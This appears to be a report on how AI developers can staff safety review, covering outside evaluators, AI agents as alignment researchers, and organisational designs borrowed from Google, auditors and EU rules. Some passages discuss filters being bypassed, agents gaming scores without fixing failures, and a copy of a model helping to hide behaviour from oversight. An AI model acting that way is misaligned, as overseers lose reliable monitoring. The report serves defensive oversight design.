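Developers have not published how many hours their staff spend hosting evaluators. METR thanked employees at all four companies in its spring pilot for "substantial effort" on a process that had no template. At OpenAI in the summer, someone accompanied the two researchers whenever they were on site, and the company received a 61-page internal report to read and act on.

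Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the evaluators' effort in the Anthropic assessment at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews. If each interview took an employee two hours, including preparation, the interviews used only about 30 hours of staff time. Collecting the data, explaining it and deciding what to redact probably took much longer.

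Suppose two evaluators work at the invented developer for the six weeks before release, for a total of 480 hours. Its safety staff spend 20 hours setting up access, 8 hours a week answering questions and 20 hours checking the final report for secrets. These staff hours are guesses, and they total 88. The company therefore gains 392 hours, or about 65 a week, which is a little over half of its weekly shortage of 120.

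If a member of the safety team also has to accompany the visitors all day, that takes another 240 hours and reduces the gain to about 25 hours a week. A security guard could do this just as well. Answering the evaluators' questions is harder to delegate, because the people who know most about a filter are usually the ones repairing it. They might have no time for the evaluators during a serious incident, so a company that wants outside review to continue through an emergency has to reserve staff hours for hosting evaluators and answering their questions, as well as for its own attacks.

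The gain also depends on what the evaluators study. If they choose their own questions, they may spend all six weeks on something outside the company's planned attacks. That could be their most useful work, because they may notice something everyone inside the company has missed, but the company would still have all its planned attacks left to run.

### Do outside groups only move the shortage?

The same few organisations appear in most of these arrangements. METR has worked inside or closely with Anthropic and OpenAI several times in 2026, and its spring report also covered Google and Meta. METR and Apollo have a combined twelve people embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, during which its members can't do the same work at another developer.

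Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubts that six evaluators are enough even for Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, and Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell's company sells security services, but the staffing figures support his doubt. Glass.ai counts 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which Anthropic considers too low. Even at that count, each evaluator would have to follow the work of about twenty people.

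Outside groups recruit from much the same pool as developers. If METR hires an attack specialist from a developer, the total number of attack specialists stays the same. The move can still help because the developer can no longer transfer the specialist to incident response, and the specialist can use what they learn about one developer's methods to test another's, as far as confidentiality allows. Some researchers may also be willing to review a developer's models but not to work for the developer, and outside groups can recruit them as additional reviewers.

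More funding could enlarge the pool of reviewers over several years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If staff cost $500,000 a year each, $2 billion would pay for 800 people over that period, more than twice the 373 safety staff whom Glass.ai found at four developers. But much of the money will presumably go to other things, and new recruits need training from experienced people.

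Accenture's independence is also open to doubt, because Anthropic is paying it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments to deploy AI, so it may hesitate to publish findings that would make its other clients more cautious. Auditors who sell advice to the companies they audit face a similar conflict.

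A shortage of experts would matter less if ordinary auditors could do the job by following a standard. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why they can't yet. Companies do not make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an advanced system would try to escape human control. Evaluators have to invent much of the method while applying it. Until that changes, a funder with a billion dollars will find it easier to hire testers for well-understood problems than people who can judge an unfamiliar safety argument.

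### Automated researchers

AI models could be a much larger source of labour, because a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

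Researchers could measure all ten failures. An agent with a reliable score can try a remedy, check whether the score improves and try another, many more times than a person could. This method only works if somebody has already noticed the failure and built a test for it. Traffic bypassed Anthropic's biological weapons filters for eleven months without anyone knowing, so nobody had a score for it.

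An agent may also improve the score without removing the underlying problem. A model trained not to give sycophantic answers on one test might still give them in conversations the test doesn't cover, so a person or another system has to test it on new examples. Fixes that work on small open models may not work on the largest ones.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI can repair known flaws than that it can find unknown ones. Automating repairs could still ease the shortage of reviewers. At the invented developer, retraining the filter against a new jailbreak takes 80 hours a week and has a fairly clear measure of success. If agents did half of this work, the engineers would have 40 more hours a week, a third of the review time the company lacks. Giving agents the measurable work and people the rest would also fit Holmström and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured tasks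 in a separate job. But the head of safety would have to assign the freed hours to review, and an engineer who trained the filter still should not be its only reviewer.

### Can AI judge a safety proposal?

Much of challenge work is deciding which argument to believe or which experiment to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models to choose one safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with the researchers' estimate of 77% for people.

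A judge who guessed at random on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20. The best model's result is at the edge of that range, so it could be luck, especially since it was the best of several models. The estimate for people is well above the range. It is also well below 100%, which suggests that even experts often disagree about what makes a good proposal.

In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. A score slightly below half would probably be bad luck rather than a consistent preference for worse proposals. Still, models improved greatly at mathematics and software over the same months without visibly improving on this test.

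TASTE does not measure whether a model can find an error in a release report, which may be easier than choosing between two proposals with no further information. Experts' labels are also imperfect, since some of the proposals they preferred may turn out badly. But a company that let a model decide which reviews to run first, or which objections to a release were serious, would rely on the kind of judgement for which the evidence is weakest.

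### One model as guard and reviewer

Suppose the invented developer uses a model to block dangerous requests, and an attacker sends 1,000 of them. The model blocks 900 and misses 100. The developer then has a second model review the traffic. If the second model also misses one dangerous request in ten, but its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it will miss about 10 of the 100.

A reviewer that is a copy of the guard and works from the same instructions may overlook all 100 of the guard's misses, because whatever made a request look harmless the first time will make it look harmless again. The log would then appear clean. Partial overlap is more likely in practice. If half of the guard's misses come from a blind spot that both models share, the reviewer overlooks those 50 and about 5 of the others, more than five times as many as an independent reviewer would.

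Having a copy of a model review that model's work is a new form of the self-review threat. The copy has no salary to protect, but it shares the model's blind spots and may favour text that resembles its own. If training has given the model a tendency to hide certain behaviour, a copy may help to hide it, so adding copies would not make the review much safer.

Giving the reviewer different instructions, more time or access to other records should reduce the overlap in what the two models miss. Using another developer's model would probably reduce it further, though models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. The company can measure the remaining overlap by planting known attacks in the traffic and counting how many get past both models. People have to devise some of those attacks so that the test isn't limited to ones models can already generate.

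Anthropic tried open self-review when it had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 check a draft of its August risk report. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and that the model could read internal message channels, documents and code, which is more than OpenAI lets its embedded evaluators see. The model began its review by stating that a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models, then called the section candid and largely faithful before listing three criticisms. Publishing the criticisms was a sensible use of a reviewer with a known conflict, because readers can assess an objection whoever raises it, but the reviewer's praise is much weaker evidence.

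### Which work can machines take over now?

Human reviewers already rely on AI agents, though some have reservations about the agents' work. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to agents because there was so much material. According to Mother Jones, the three acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

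Outside evaluators with little time on site are therefore especially vulnerable to the weaknesses of AI reviewers. An investigation team with three people and six days may have to choose between an unreliable summary and none. The team can check the summaries by comparing a random sample with the original transcripts. If they check 60 and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one summary in twenty has one. The sample won't reveal problems in transcripts that nobody gave to the AI reviewers, which is how Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed an incident.

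Searching large records, as Anthropic did with its transcripts in the summer, is still the task where AI systems can save reviewers the most work. A model can also repeat every known attack on each new version of a filter, produce thousands of variations of those attacks, and compare a draft safety argument with the records it cites. In each case, a person can quickly check any problem the model finds.

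Suppose models save half of the 130 hours a week that the invented company needs for attacks, demonstrations and tests, and two thirds of the 30 hours it needs for checking the safety argument. These proportions are also guesses. If people spend 15 hours a week checking the models' output, the net saving would be 70 hours, and the company's shortage would fall from 120 hours a week to 50.

The two attack specialists could then do most of the remaining challenge work themselves. They would spend less time running attacks and more time working out which attacks nobody has thought of, whether a log shows no problems because the system is safe or because the monitor is broken, and whether the evidence justifies waiting. People should still do the 20 hours of work on the release case for now, because models do poorly at that kind of judgement and the product executive needs someone to question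 about the answer.

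## Which arrangement suits which organisation?

AI models and outside evaluators can reduce a shortage of reviewers, but a company still has to divide the work of protecting deployments and challenging them among its own staff. It has to find time for reviews, keep reviewers independent, make sure they know the system, and have enough people ready for an emergency. Improving one of these usually makes another worse.

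### Six ways to divide the work

In a pooled team, everyone may either protect deployments or challenge them, and one manager assigns the work by urgency. The company makes the fullest use of its staff this way, but reviews stop whenever protective work increases.

Reserved time keeps staff in the pool and sets aside some of their hours for review. Those hours can't go to urgent work unless a named person approves, but an engineer may still spend them attacking their own filter.

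With rotation, people build safeguards for a year or so, attack them for a year, and then return to building. They bring fresh knowledge to the review and become better builders. But a reviewer who will soon work for their old manager again has a reason to be gentle.

Under recusal, a colleague who had no part in the work reviews it. This takes few extra resources, but two engineers who review each other's filters may both be lenient. Trading favours is harder if Ana reviews Ben, Ben reviews Carla and Carla reviews Ana. The nuclear industry used recusal when it barred mock attackers from their home sites.

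A separate challenge team has its own manager and no duty to run safeguards. Its hours are less likely to be diverted than hours reserved for challenge work in a shared staff pool, although a senior manager can still lend its members to protection work.

Outside reviewers work for another organisation, and their terms vary as widely as those of the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. They can keep working during an incident if someone has time to answer their questions, but they usually can't help with repairs.

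| Arrangement | Time for review | Independence | Knowledge of the system | People for an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled team | Poor | Poor | Very good | Everyone |
| Reserved time | Good, if somebody else takes the excess protective work | Poor | Very good | Everyone, with approval for the reserved hours |
| Rotation | Good, if nobody recalls the reviewers | Fair, because reviewers return to their old team | Good | Protective staff, plus reviewers with recent experience of repairs |
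| Recusal with cross-review | No protection | Fair, because it stops self-review but not favours | Good | Everyone, but people who help with a repair can't review it |
| Separate internal team | Good, unless a senior manager lends its staff | Good, except from executives above both teams | Good at first, then declining | Protective staff, unless the company lends reviewers |
| Outside reviewers | Good while the contract lasts | Very good, if the company can't choose or drop them | Limited, and dependent on access | Protective staff, minus the hours they spend on hosting |

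The ratings are judgements, and a company can combine several arrangements. Reserved time and recusal go together especially well. Reserved time sets aside hours for the work, recusal determines who may do it, and neither requires a new team.

### Google's limit on operational work

Google's site reliability engineers keep its online services running and are also supposed to write software that makes those services more reliable. Alarms and requests keep interrupting them, so Google has long reserved time for the software work.

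According to the *Introduction* to Google's book on this work, these engineers may spend at most half their time on operations, which include answering alarms, handling tickets and doing manual tasks. Google measures how they spend their time. If a team goes over the limit, Google sends the excess work back to the product's developers, who take over bugs and tickets and join the on-call rota until the load is back to 50%. Google can also add engineers to the team without giving it more services to run.

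The limit can hold only if somebody else does the excess work. At the invented developer with ten safety staff, protective work takes 340 of the team's 400 hours, or 85%. Under Google's rule, the safety team would keep 200 hours of protective work and hand the other 140, the equivalent of three and a half full-time people, to product engineers. The team would then have 200 hours for challenge work, enough to cover the 180 it requires. The product executive would probably object, and the product engineers would need training before they could run a misuse filter. Google acknowledges that its approach needs strong support from management.

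There is some evidence that the limit holds. Google's *Eliminating Toil* reports that in quarterly surveys the engineers spent about 33% of their time on toil, Google's word for the manual, repetitive work of running a service. That is well below the 50% limit, but some individuals reported 80%. Toil may also be only part of what the limit covers, because a later workbook from Google applies the 50% to other operational work too. All the figures come from Google, and neither chapter reports how often the company has sent work back to developers.

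Microsoft's *Key SRE principles and practices*, a guide to site reliability engineering, calls the 50% figure "somewhat arbitrary" but says it seems to work as a goal for many people.

An AI developer would have to make the rule stricter in two ways. Google averages the time over several quarters or a year because operational work comes in bursts. A safety team could therefore spend all six weeks before a release on protective work and still average 50% for the year, if such work took up about 43% of its time in the other 46 weeks. The company should set review hours for each release. It should also count them for each person, because the team's average might stay within the limit even if both attack specialists repaired filters full time.

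### Who may review what, and after how long?

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) bar internal auditors from assessing specific activities for which they used to be responsible. If they had that responsibility within the past 12 months, they are presumed not to be objective. They may still give advice about the activity if they disclose their former role.

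The rule also applies to managers. If the head of internal audit also runs another function, somebody outside the audit department must oversee any audit of that function. By the same reasoning, a head of safety who runs the filters shouldn't supervise a review of them, even if the reviewers didn't help build them.

A twelve-month wait before engineers can review safeguards they worked on may suit an AI developer poorly. A company that releases a model every six weeks gets through eight or nine releases in a year and may have replaced a filter entirely by then, but a threshold an engineer chose two years ago may still be in use. It would make more sense to bar engineers from reviewing a safeguard for as long as it contains their work, though neither rule does much to address blind spots.

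In a small team, recusal may leave nobody to do the review. Under the audit standards, the organisation can then assign someone else, postpone the audit, change its scope or hire an outsider. Changing the scope seems the riskiest option for a misuse filter, because the audit would leave out the part everyone worked on, which is probably also the most important.

A company can avoid some of this by planning reviews when it assigns the building work. If all four of the invented developer's filter engineers work on every filter, none of them can review any, but if two engineers build each filter, the other two can review it. The disadvantage is that if a filter fails at night, only two people know it well.

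The standards also warn against some ways of rewarding auditors, such as judging them mainly by the opinions of the managers they audit or by the number of problems they find.

### When European financial firms must use outsiders

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets many financial firms use their own staff to attack their systems, but only under strict conditions. Even ordinary security tests require independent testers, though these may be employees. Firms that regulators select must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. If a firm uses its own staff for these attacks, it must bring in outsiders for every third one, which would be only once in nine years if attacks took place every three years. Banks that the EU classifies as significant may use only outside testers.

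A firm needs its regulator's approval to use internal testers. The regulator must verify that the firm has set aside enough resources and avoided conflicts of interest. The firm must also get its intelligence about likely attackers from outside. More detailed rules from the European Commission require a team leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months. A mixed team of employees and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement for outsiders by adding a consultant to its own team.

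Somebody who has worked at the firm for a year, but not on the systems under test, satisfies both this 12-month rule and the auditors' rule, although the two look like opposites. The auditors' rule excludes people who recently ran the activity. The 12-month rule excludes people who recently joined the firm, probably because newcomers know too little, or because a firm could otherwise hire a contractor for a few weeks and call them an employee.

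The Commission's rules also require a firm to give its internal testers enough resources and to make sure that using them doesn't weaken its defences or leave too few people for other IT work. In exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to critical services, the employee in charge of the test may suspend it. The twelve-week minimum for the attack phase still applies, so a suspension should delay the test without cutting it short.

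Three people attacking full time for twelve weeks would work 1,440 hours. An AI developer that releases a model every six weeks could not fit this in before each release, but it could attack all its safeguards on this scale once a year. It is too early to tell how well the rules work, because the Commission's detailed requirements date from 2025 and few firms can have completed more than one test under them.

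### Does a separate team lose touch?

The strongest objection to separation is that a small challenge team may slowly become useless. Its members stop hearing about changes to the safeguards and go on attacking last year's weak points. Colleagues come to see them as people who delay launches, and avoid them. The reviewers are still independent, but they know too little to find serious flaws and have too little influence to get any fixed.

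Google's introduction describes how this can happen when one team writes software and another runs it. The two teams have different vocabularies and ideas about risk, and they may lose trust in each other. The operations team adds checks to every launch, so the developers do fewer official launches and call more of their changes "incremental updates". The account comes from the executive who founded Google's alternative, so it may be unfair to the older system, but the behaviour is easy to imagine at an AI developer. How a company classifies a release can matter a great deal, as it did when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

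#### Effective challenge at US banks

US bank regulators have tried to define what reviewers need besides independence. Banks use statistical models, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises them to subject those models to "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence to get it changed.

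This guidance replaced a 2011 version in April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The older version covered separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers in detail. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) calls the change a notable shift. The regulators now care more about how rigorous and effective a review is than about the organisation chart, though they still mention that developers' and reviewers' incentives may conflict.

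The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for not following it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. An AI developer can use the idea of effective challenge but can't treat the guidance as a standard for its own models.

The regulators have a point, since a separate reporting line does not make anyone good at finding flaws. But reviewers' independence and standing depend on who sets their pay and whether a release can go ahead without them. An outsider can also see from a chart who reports to whom, but needs time and expertise to tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

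#### Keeping reviewers informed and influential

The main objection to separating reviewers from engineers is that the reviewers become isolated, but a company can prevent this. It can give reviewers the same access to code, logs and incident reports as the engineers, and have engineers join the review team for a year at a time. After the reviewers stage a secret attack, the two teams can hold a joint exercise, as European banks do.

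How recently reviewers worked on a system may matter a lot. In an earlier example, a filter had ten serious weaknesses, and an insider found eight but reported only six. Suppose reviewers who have just left the filter group also find eight, and report them all. If they then find 10% fewer each quarter as their knowledge goes out of date, they will report fewer than six after three quarters. With these invented numbers, the company would need someone with recent experience to join the reviewers about every six months to keep them reporting more than the insider.

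Reviewers' influence is harder to create, but a few rules would help. The company can hold a release until the reviewers have reported, and it can require executives who reject a finding to explain why in writing. A measured change in a model's abilities or safeguards should trigger a review, whatever the company calls the release. These rules give even unpopular reviewers some power, but only while the chief executive enforces them.

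Bank regulators also allow a bank to use a model before its review is complete if the need is urgent. The bank should then warn the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer in a similar position could release a model to a small group of customers until the review is complete.

### What the EU's AI code separates

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is written for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations covered by its safety chapter, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

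The code divides responsibility for "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, into four parts. A company presumably complies if it assigns them as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives whose work may create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product. They manage the risk, including the safeguards and the response to serious incidents.
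- **Support and monitoring**, which includes risk assessments, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** goes to somebody such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

The code expressly bars the executive who monitors systemic risk from business activities that may create it, which keeps that executive apart from those who want to release the model. The code is less clear about a head of safety who both runs the filters and judges them. Managing safeguards is part of owning the risk, which suggests that somebody else should monitor them. But running a misuse filter is not an obvious example of a business activity that may create systemic risk, so a company could probably argue that its head of safety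 may do both.

Smaller companies have more freedom. One board member can take primary responsibility for oversight, and the board can provide assurance by assessing the process periodically. Smaller companies still need an executive to support and monitor risk management, but the code doesn't repeat for them the ban on that executive running research or product development.

Boards must also oversee whether the people responsible have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum for any of these, but it does set deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer normally has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must also complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. A company short of staff could meet that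 deadline with a less thorough assessment. The code requires rigorous tests, but a regulator can check when an assessment was completed much more easily than how rigorous it was.

### Designs for 5, 20 and 100 safety staff

The three designs below are illustrations with invented hours, and a company should adjust them to its own workload. In all three, everyone works 40 hours a week, and "emergency" has the same narrow definition as in the written rules described earlier.

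The EU's minimum of three internal testers roughly illustrates why an organisation's size matters. Three people are 60% of a staff of five, 15% of a staff of 20 and 3% of a staff of 100.

#### Five people

A company has a head of safety, three engineers and one attack specialist, who together work 200 hours a week. They form a pooled team that reserves 40 hours for review, 30 from the specialist and 10 from the engineers, and spends the other 160 on protective work. The company divides its safeguards into three parts and assigns each to a different pair of engineers, so two engineers can repair each part and the third can review it.

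Twice a year, before a major release, two outside reviewers come for three weeks and work a combined 240 hours. Using the hosting times guessed earlier, hosting them takes 64 hours of staff time, for a net gain of 176 hours. The company takes the hosting time from protective work, because taking it from the internal review would mean the outsiders partly replaced that review.

All five report to the head of safety. The specialist and the outsiders send their findings, unedited, to a named board member, who also has to approve the specialist's pay.

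In an emergency, protection comes first, so the head of safety may move everyone to repairs for three working days, or longer if the board member agrees. A team this small needs its best attacker's help in a serious incident, so the release moves back by a day for every day of review lost.

The design depends heavily on the specialist, whose resignation would remove three quarters of the reserved hours. A standing contract with the outside reviewers would provide some cover. For the written rules, the company could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which has sections on defining responsibilities and allocating resources.

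#### Twenty people

A company with 20 safety staff, who work 800 hours a week between them, has enough people for a small separate team. Fourteen people, including their manager, build and run the safeguards, five attack and review them, and one is the head of safety.

Three of the five reviewers are permanent. The other two come from the protective group for a year each, with a new one arriving every six months. They may not review anything that still contains their work. Together the five spend 200 hours a week on review. Each of the fourteen people in the protective group also spends four hours a week reviewing a colleague's work, which adds 56 hours, so about a third of the staff's time is spent on challenge.

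The head of safety manages only the protective group. The challenge team's leader reports to an executive who is responsible for neither the safeguards nor the release date, perhaps the chief lawyer. This leader also writes the rotating members' performance reviews for their year on the team, and the members' old managers can't change those reviews.

In an emergency, the head of safety may borrow one rotating member immediately, but needs the executive's approval to borrow the second. The three permanent reviewers stay on the review, keeping it at 120 hours a week or more, unless the chief executive signs a note listing what will go untested. The company delays the release until it has made up the hours borrowed from the review. If the protective group needs more than its remaining 504 hours four weeks in a row, product engineers take on the excess work, as they do at Google.

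The rotating members know the current safeguards, so they are the most useful people to borrow, and their absence will weaken the review most. If they spend much of the year on loan, the three permanent members' knowledge of the safeguards will gradually go out of date, and the company should stop the loans and hire instead.

#### One hundred people

A staff of 100 has 4,000 hours a week, enough to give each of the four parts of the EU code its own staff. Here, 72 people build and run the safeguards, and 24 work in a separate challenge department with 960 hours a week. The remaining four check whether the planned reviews took place, whether managers returned borrowed hours and whether anyone altered the findings.

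The challenge department has three groups of eight, for misuse, security and the model's own behaviour. Its leader compares their standards and looks for safeguards that all three rely on. Six of the 24 posts rotate each year. The protective staff spend a tenth of their time, 288 hours a week, attacking safeguards they or their colleagues built. This helps them find faults early but does not count towards the review before a release.

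The 72 report to the head of product, who is accountable for the risk. The challenge department reports to a chief risk officer who runs neither research nor product development and can take a disagreement directly to the board's risk committee. The four checkers report to that committee.

Eight of the 72 protective staff form an emergency reserve. They normally automate routine work but can stop at any time, which frees 320 hours a week without interrupting any reviews. If that isn't enough, the chief risk officer may lend up to four reviewers for a week at a time, with no more than two from any one group. That leaves at least 800 hours for review.

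Even this company needs outside reviewers, because all 100 people may share a false belief, as Anthropic's staff seem to have done before METR's 2025 review.

#### The ten-person developer

The invented developer with ten safety staff is almost large enough for a separate review team. If it put three people permanently on review, each group would be 60 hours short. The reviewers would have 120 hours for work that needs 180, and the other seven would have 280 hours for protective work that needs 340.

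Product engineers could take 60 hours of protective work a week off the safety team, equivalent to one and a half people. Two outside evaluators would add a net 65 hours a week in the six weeks before a release, by the earlier estimate. Together these would just about cover the shortage if the evaluators agreed to run some of the planned attacks. If the product executive refused to lend anyone, the company would do better to keep its pooled team, reserve the hours it can and postpone the release.
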